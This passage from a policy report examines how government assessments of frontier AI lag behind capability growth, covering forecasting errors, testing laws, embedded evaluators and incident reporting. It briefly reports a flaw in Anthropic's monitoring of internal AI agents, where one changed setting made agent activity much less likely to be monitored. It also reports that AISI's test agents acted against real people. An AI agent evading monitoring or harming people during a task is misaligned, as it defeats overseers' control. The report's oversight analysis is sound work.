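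These findings are consistent with the official warnings of early 2026. Developers had said that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and the trial didn't rule it out either. Bengio and colleagues' report, published fifteen days before the trial's results, called the evidence mixed, which was a better description than most of the 77 forecasters would have given. But an official who had read the benchmark scores and privately expected a quarter of AI-assisted beginners to succeed would have overestimated their success rate by a factor of five.

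### Forecasters outside government

Forecasters with no official position also underestimated AI, at least on benchmarks. The best record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about risks to humanity. The answers to 38 questions were known by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

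| Test | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four events weren't independent, because a better model usually improves on every test at once. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones. The superforecasters made the larger mistake, although one would normally trust them to avoid it. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts' forecasts.

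The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply sceptical of all new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. One could still describe both errors as a failure to follow the trend. Across the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends, and even their combined forecasts didn't clearly beat it.

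Accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on the risk of human extinction or other long-run catastrophes. The tournament therefore gives little support for settling arguments about AI risk by listening to whoever forecast best.

#### A benchmark years ahead of schedule

In a later study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

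The median expert also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, these estimates implied that the risk rose fivefold in the spring of 2025. Yet o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial that summer, which found no detectable increase in the number of beginners who finished. The experts expected AI to match the top team much later than it did, and they may also have overestimated how much this would raise the risk. These errors partly cancel out, so correcting only the first would have made an estimate of the danger worse.

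Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 forecasters again after the forecasters had learned the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters now expect 7% of AI-assisted beginners to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Those figures could be too low, given the errors that newer models no longer make.

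#### The 2026 updates

Forecasters have been revising their views upwards. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, came out before the survey closed. In under three weeks, the longest measured time horizon had risen by most of the amount that the experts expected over more than eight months.

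Median forecasts don't show how many forecasters anticipated the progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also found low medians, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a very hard programming test by 2030.

Forecasts over a single year have a more mixed record. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of predictions for 2025 that was designed around a scenario of very fast progress, and so presumably attracted people who took that possibility seriously. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The AI Futures Project had itself published such a scenario, *AI 2027*, and its *Grading AI 2027's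 2025 Predictions* reportedly found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

In 2026, at least one forecaster who expected fast progress turned out to be too cautious. Cotra had put an 80% chance on the longest 50% time horizon being above 15 hours by the end of the year, and an 80% chance on its being below 40 hours. A model reached about 12 hours in February. People who expected fast progress had been roughly right or too bold in 2025, so forecasts do not always underestimate progress.

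### One mistake, made in many places

Governments don't seem to have been much worse at forecasting than anyone else. The April 2026 survey allows a rough comparison. Its median expert forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours on 31 December, which is exactly the result of starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubling every seven months. Bengio and colleagues used the same doubling time, but they started from 30 minutes in December 2025, which gives less than two hours at the end of 2026. The outside experts' forecast was nearly twice as high because they had newer data, not because they expected faster growth.

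This suggests two separate problems. The first is lag, because officials started from an old measurement, and fresher evidence would have fixed that. The second is an error of judgement, because officials and outsiders both assumed that growth would continue at its long-run average when it had probably sped up. Fresher evidence would have helped with that only indirectly.

Shared sources partly explain the shared error. Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the Forecasting Research Institute for their forecasts, including those on FrontierMath. When an official report repeats an outside forecast that fails, treating the failure as evidence against both groups counts it twice. Officials may have a particular tendency to err on the side of least drama, but these results can be explained without it, since superforecasters outside government made the same kind of mistake.

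It may get harder to tell whether the errors lean toward underestimation. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If tests stop distinguishing the best models from good ones, officials who cite only measured capabilities will tend to underestimate the most capable models.

### When a false alarm is worth it

One defence of cautious officials is that they are right to demand strong evidence before raising an alarm. If a ministry warns about a danger and turns out to be wrong, fewer people may listen the next time. Rules written in haste can stay in force after the fear that prompted them has passed. Restrictions on what models will say about biology also hinder doctors and researchers, who use the answers far more often than terrorists do. On this view, a few underestimates are acceptable if they help officials stay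 credible.

The usual reply is that the two kinds of error don't cost the same. Suppose that a precaution costs *C*, and that it would prevent a loss of *L* if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of damage, it is worth taking once the chance of that damage exceeds 2%. Officials who waited until they were 90% sure would lose a lot of money on average. But if the precaution costs £25 million, the threshold rises to 50%, and demanding strong evidence looks much more sensible. Those who demand strong evidence and those who would act on less may disagree more about which precautions are under discussion than about AI.

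The formula also shows why a record of false alarms proves little. An official who acts on 2% risks will see nothing happen 49 times out of 50, and may still have been right to act every time. Counting those warnings as overestimates confuses a decision to act with a prediction that the harm will occur. False alarms do harm if people stop listening, but one can include that harm in *C*, which raises the threshold for acting but does not remove it.

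Neither argument justifies publishing a low estimate. Both are about how much evidence should trigger action, which depends on what each reader stands to lose from a wrong decision. If the real risk is 3% and an official states it as 1.5% to avoid a fuss, a hospital with a threshold of 2% will wrongly do nothing. An official who inflates a 1% risk to 3% because disasters are so harmful makes the opposite mistake, since the hospital's threshold already accounts for that harm.

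In the biosecurity study, the median expert estimated that if AI could help half of non-experts make a dangerous virus, the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25%, and that safeguards on models plus screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would cut it to 0.4%. With at least 100,000 deaths in each such epidemic, the difference is at least 850 expected deaths a year. These experts misjudged the virology benchmark by years, and the laboratory trial suggests that AI is nowhere near helping half of non-experts make such a virus. Even if their estimate of the benefit is ten times too high, preventing 85 expected deaths a year would justify a cheap screening rule, though it would be a much weaker argument for keeping a useful model off the market.

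## Institutional designs that could shorten the lag

A government can shorten the lag by getting evidence sooner or by writing it up faster. Which helps more depends on the assessment. Of the 48 days it took AISI to describe Claude Mythos Preview, 42 passed before Anthropic announced the model, so faster writing could hardly have helped. More of the lag in the *International AI Safety Report* comes after publication, because people may rely on one edition for a year.

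### Legal power to test models

The European Union has the strongest testing power now in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Developers can legally refuse testing by AISI, but refusing the Commission could lead to a large fine.

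This power should shorten discovery, but only to a limited extent, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market and exempts much of the research and testing they do beforehand. The Commission probably could not have demanded access to a model like Mythos Preview during the 42 days before its announcement. It would have a better chance with one like Mythos 5.1, which the public can buy only with extra safeguards, because the Commission can ask for deeper access than a customer gets. The power is only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well it works. Officials also need skilled people and finished tests to make much use of it.

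Britain has no equivalent. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to test models. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

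On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to their models if it alone required testing by law.

The risk is real, since a developer loses less by staying out of Britain than by staying out of the whole European Union. But AISI lost early access to some models in September 2026 without any such law, so avoiding legislation doesn't secure access. The EU will be the best test of Reynolds's argument, which will be much stronger if developers start keeping their leading models out of Europe to avoid the Commission's evaluations.

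The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to help secure a global convention on AI safety and security. Testers don't need a treaty or a testing law to examine open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because any institute can download them once they are released.

### Approval before release

Members of the US Congress have put forward three serious proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

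Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than officials, would assess the models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on similar organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

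Requiring approval means someone assesses a model before the public gets it, but doesn't necessarily shorten the lag. Suppose Anthropic had applied for approval on the day it announced Mythos Preview, and the reviewers had taken 20 business days. Their assessment would have come 70 days after Anthropic's staff got the model, whereas AISI's post came after 48. A company facing a slow review would also have a reason to keep using its model internally in the meantime. If the law covered only release, nobody outside the company would have to examine that use.

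Waiting can also make people less safe. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work, which a four-week review would have delayed. Congress could exempt such partners, but someone would then have to decide who qualified.

Outsiders also learn little from approval alone. Unless the regulator published its findings, a hospital would know that a model had passed but not what an attacker could do with it.

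### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would start assessment earlier by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal deployment and before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, and the bill was still a discussion draft in early December. Under the Act, evaluators could have begun testing Mythos Preview before 24 February, whereas AISI apparently had to wait until April.

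The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. This would make the lag matter less, though it would not shorten any part of it. If a time horizon doubled every nine months instead of every 4.5, a 14-month-old figure would be too low by a factor of about 3 instead of nearly 9.

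Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Over those 18 months, time horizons would grow about 6-fold if they doubled every seven months, or 16-fold if they doubled every 4.5 months.

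#### Two trials

Outside evaluators have already worked inside AI companies, though not as government officials. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two voluntary visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. For example, changing one software setting made the system mislabel the agents' activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

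In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The visits are good evidence that people on site can find things remote testers would miss. They are weaker evidence about lag, because neither was meant to measure what a new model could do, and the second began only after the harm happened.

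Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. On a strictly quarterly schedule, the public would wait about six weeks on average, and up to three months, to read a finding. That average is barely shorter than AISI's 48 days, so evaluators would need a quicker way to report anything serious. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body. If that failed, evaluators would go to a government body as the practice matures.

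#### Secrecy, capture and staff

Developers worry that on-site evaluators will overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment. Other industries have dealt with this for decades. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems, and nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points within a site. Working on site can be more secure than remote testing, because the company doesn't have to expose passwords or sensitive parts of a model over the internet.

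Legal trouble is harder to prevent. An evaluator who finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work as advertised holds evidence that a court could demand. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass a company would not reassure anyone. They suggest letting developers redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They also mention a clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication, which would protect the company but defeat much of the assessment's purpose.

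Another risk is capture, in which evaluators come to share a company's outlook or hope to work there. Some senior American bank examiners cannot take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. A similar rule for AI would help, but the field is small and people often change jobs within it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, had 13 writers and 5 advisers. Since working on it, one writer has moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives reports under that law. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but a strict ban on such moves could deter many of the people a government would want to hire.

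Money is another limit, at least in the United States. If an embedded evaluator cost $400,000 a year including support, the American center's $10 million budget would pay for 25 of them and nothing else. Lower salaries need not prevent hiring, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has attracted leading technical staff while paying less than the private sector. But evaluators who move into a company's offices have less time to test models before release, so the government could gain early warning from one developer and lose it from another.

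#### Voluntary or required

Companies may host evaluators before any law requires it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to doing so, in Anthropic's case permanently. A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

A voluntary scheme exposes the companies that join to bad publicity and lawsuits that other companies avoid. Companies with the most to hide therefore have the least reason to join, which is probably the best argument for making participation mandatory. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for legislation requiring independent monitors at every company.

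### Testing during training and internal use

A government can test a model early without placing staff in a company's offices. Developers could send an institute checkpoints at agreed stages of training, or give it access to a model on the day their own staff start using it. Same-day access would have let AISI start testing Mythos Preview at least 36 days earlier, if AISI first received the model in April.

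Tests of an unfinished model can mislead, because later training may add abilities. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulation that the earlier one had failed. An institute that tested during training would therefore have to repeat its tests, which takes staff time and computing power. Testing when internal use begins is probably the better compromise, because by then the developer considers the model good enough to rely on.

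These arrangements are mostly voluntary. California's SB 53 has a weaker requirement, that developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement, so a quarterly summary sent on a random date would have had about a 46% chance of falling in that period. Even then, officials would have had only the company's own account. Illinois requires an annual independent audit of developers' compliance with its AI law, but several new models could appear between audits.

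### Incident reports

Officials can learn from incident reports about problems that nobody thought to test for. The reporting period under each rule below starts when a company learns of an incident or establishes that one has occurred. The last column applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported about 26 days after finding it.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Days saved, if they had covered the breach |
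|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, although signing the code is voluntary | Five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 2 to 15 days for other harms | 21 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 11 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 |

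Even the shortest of these deadlines would have cut the government's wait only from 84 days to 61, because OpenAI took about 58 days to notice the breach. A reporting duty can't make a company notice a breach sooner, which is a good reason to combine it with evaluators who check the company's monitoring, as METR did at Anthropic.

A law's definition of a reportable incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's law concentrates on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered a break-in at a portal for health statistics. Even if it had, a report to a California office would not have reached Australia unless someone at the office had passed it on. The public will wait longer still, because the state plans to publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

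A broader definition would capture more incidents but also overwhelm officials with minor ones. Singer and colleagues consider the sorting of incident reports one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The Medicare case shows why sorting matters, because Australian officials took another 12 days to ask for details after OpenAI's email arrived.

### AISI's voluntary alternative

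In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) says it thinks rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier models, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. It offers to help developers and others establish good technical practice, which could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

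This approach can start immediately, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Engineers can also revise a technical practice much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Companies may tell a partner things they would keep from a regulator with the power to fine them. AISI has had some success spreading its methods this way, since AI safety non-profits around the world use its evaluation tools. But using free software is a much smaller commitment than letting a government examine an unreleased model.

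Testers would also benefit from better practice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a cyber test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October. If the pause began when AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, it lasted about eight weeks, more than three times as long as the 17-day interruption of British access to American models.

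Whether a voluntary approach is enough depends mainly on the least cooperative developer. If every leading company takes part, AISI could see new models sooner than any bill now proposed would allow. But AISI cannot compel a company that stays out to give it access, and that company's models may well be the ones officials most need to know about.

### The Key Updates of 2025

The best-tested way to publish evidence sooner is the Key Update, a short supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*. After the first full edition in January 2025, Bengio's team issued one update in October, on capabilities and risks, and another in November, on technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition came out in February 2026, nearly four months after the first update and just over two months after the second.

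In their article on the October update, Bengio and colleagues give figures that show how much had changed since the start of the year.

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | October update |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | 10% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 75% | 85% |
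| Software tasks completed with 50% reliability | 40 minutes long | Over two hours long |
| Known software weaknesses exploited at the first attempt | Below 10% | Almost 30% |

They also reported that these gains had come largely without bigger training runs. This was useful to regulators because many use the computing power used in training to decide which models deserve attention. AISI also uses it as a rough guide. An official who tracked only training compute in 2025 would have missed much of the progress.

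Some of the update's findings were less alarming. Models still succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, and effects on the overall labour market were limited.

The staleness formula shows roughly how much the update helped. In October 2025, the evidence in the January report was about ten months old, long enough for a time horizon to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 4.7, depending on the doubling time. The update gave a figure from August, about two months old, which reduced the factor to between 1.2 and 1.4. The full edition gave much the same figure, "just over two hours", in February, so on this measure people who read the short update in October were as well informed as those who waited for the full report.

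But the two updates came close together, and for more than eight months before them, readers had nothing newer than the January report. If updates came every three months, each published two months after its evidence cut-off, the evidence would never be more than about five months old. Time horizons would grow at most 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold in that time, compared with 4-fold to 8.6-fold over 14 months.

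Updates take time from people who also have to write the full report, and a reader who opens last year's edition may not know that an update exists. Updates also rely on published evidence, so they can't include what a developer or a government is keeping private.

### Other ways to publish sooner

An institute could go further and maintain a few standing indicators, adding a result whenever a leading model comes out. The AI Security Institute's comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks could become one. Recent open models perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A hospital could use this to estimate how long it has before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models. The gap is now shorter than a year, so an open model may match the closed models described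 in an annual report before the next report comes out.

Indicators need constant upkeep, and METR already lacks the staff to cover every release. The best models also become too capable for the tests to measure, and when testers replace the tasks, old and new results are no longer strictly comparable. An institute could run both the old and new tasks for a while, at extra cost. Indicators favour abilities that are easy to measure, so they are a poor substitute for an explanation of what a result means.

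#### Small teams first, reviewers later

A few authors could publish a first version within days and let reviewers correct it afterwards. AISI's post on Mythos Preview, which appeared six days after the announcement, shows how quickly a small team can publish when it uses its own data. The California report on frontier AI is the closest example of publishing first and consulting later, and legislators could read its draft before the final version was ready.

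More mistakes would reach readers this way, and a correction seldom gets as much attention as an alarming first version. Labelling the text provisional and setting a revision date would help. The authors would also have to revise the whole text, which the California group did not do.

#### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts can make up for some of the time that passes after a report is published. To be useful, a forecast needs a probability, a date and a measurable outcome, such as "a 70% chance that the 80% time horizon will exceed one hour by 31 May 2026". Readers can then act on it before the next edition and later check whether the forecasters deserve their trust.

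The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the 80% time horizon at 30 minutes, which was too low by a factor of about 6 by May, when METR measured Mythos Preview. Projecting that figure forward with a seven-month doubling time would have reduced the error to a factor of 3.8, and a 4.5-month doubling time would have reduced it to 2.9. Either projection would have been much more accurate than the old figure but still far off, so forecasts can't replace new tests.

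#### Brief officials first, then the public

Some findings are too sensitive to publish immediately. AISI already shares results privately, while its public reports provide what the UK government calls "a shared evidence base". Private sharing shortens the lag for officials, but everyone else has to wait for a public summary. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' hacking abilities were growing faster, but it didn't tell the public until about three months later.

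A fixed deadline for publishing a summary, for example 30 days after the private briefing, would help. The institute could leave out methods and unfixed weaknesses but would have to state the main result. If it needed longer, it could at least announce that it had a finding and when it expected to publish. However, attackers can learn from even a bare announcement which model is worth trying.

### Dividing fast and authoritative assessments

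In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published proposals for assigning fast assessments and authoritative ones to different bodies. One reason to separate them is that speed and broad acceptance are hard to combine. A small group of specialists can publish quickly, but governments that had no part in choosing them may not trust the result. A body with members from many countries is easier to trust but usually has to consult more people.

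By 2026 a rough version of this division of labour existed. AISI published test results within days or weeks, Bengio's team summarised the research on frontier risks, and the UN panel gave a much wider range of countries a say.

However, the UN panel, which one would expect to be the slow, authoritative body, complicates the argument for a division. The evidence in its first report was about as recent as that in the *International AI Safety Report*, partly because the panel put off wider consultation. So a broad membership need not make a body slow, and governments might get much of the benefit of a division by asking one body for a quick first version of a report and a second version after consultation.

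Separate bodies have an advantage when one of them makes a mistake, because the other has no need to defend it. This works only if they are reasonably independent, but Bengio's team and the UN panel share several experts, including Bengio. Having two bodies can also confuse readers, as these two may have done by giving opposite warnings about AI research tests.

Dividing the work would be most useful if the slower body routinely checked the faster one's findings. For example, AISI could publish a result within a week, and an international panel could confirm, qualify or reject it by a set date. Officials could take less burdensome precautions after AISI's result and wait for the panel's review before taking the more burdensome ones. But neither body would learn any sooner about a model that a developer had not yet shared outside the company.

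### The designs compared

| Design | Interval shortened | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to test (EU, in force) | Discovery, mainly from release onwards | Developers may keep models out of the market | Four months old, so very little |
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act, not law) | None reliably, but an assessment comes before release | Later releases, including to defenders | The lag could have been longer than 48 days for Mythos Preview |
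| Government evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act, draft) | Discovery | Secrecy, capture and scarce staff | Two short visits by nonprofits, neither aimed at measuring new capabilities |
| Testing during training and internal use (mostly voluntary) | Discovery | Repeated tests as the model changes | Could have saved AISI at least 36 days on Mythos Preview |
| Incident reports (EU and California, with New York from January 2027) | Discovery, once the company has noticed | Work of sorting reports | Would have saved 11 to 23 of 84 days in the Medicare case |
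| Voluntary technical practice (AISI) | Discovery, if developers take part | Reluctant developers can stay out | Non-profits use AISI's tools, but the wider effort is too new to judge |
| Key Updates | Production and shelf time | Writers' time | Gave a central figure nearly four months before the full report |
| Standing indicators | Gathering, production and shelf time | Upkeep as models outgrow the tests | AISI and METR maintain partial versions |
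| Small teams with later review | Production | More errors in first versions | AISI's six-day post and California's draft |
| Forecasts with probabilities and dates | None, but old evidence misleads less | False precision | Would have cut a sixfold error to a threefold or fourfold one |
| Private briefing, then public summary | Production, first for officials and later for the public | Unequal access to findings | AISI took about three months to publish one estimate |
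| Fast and authoritative bodies | Gathering and production | Conflicting messages | A rough version exists, but the bodies share experts |
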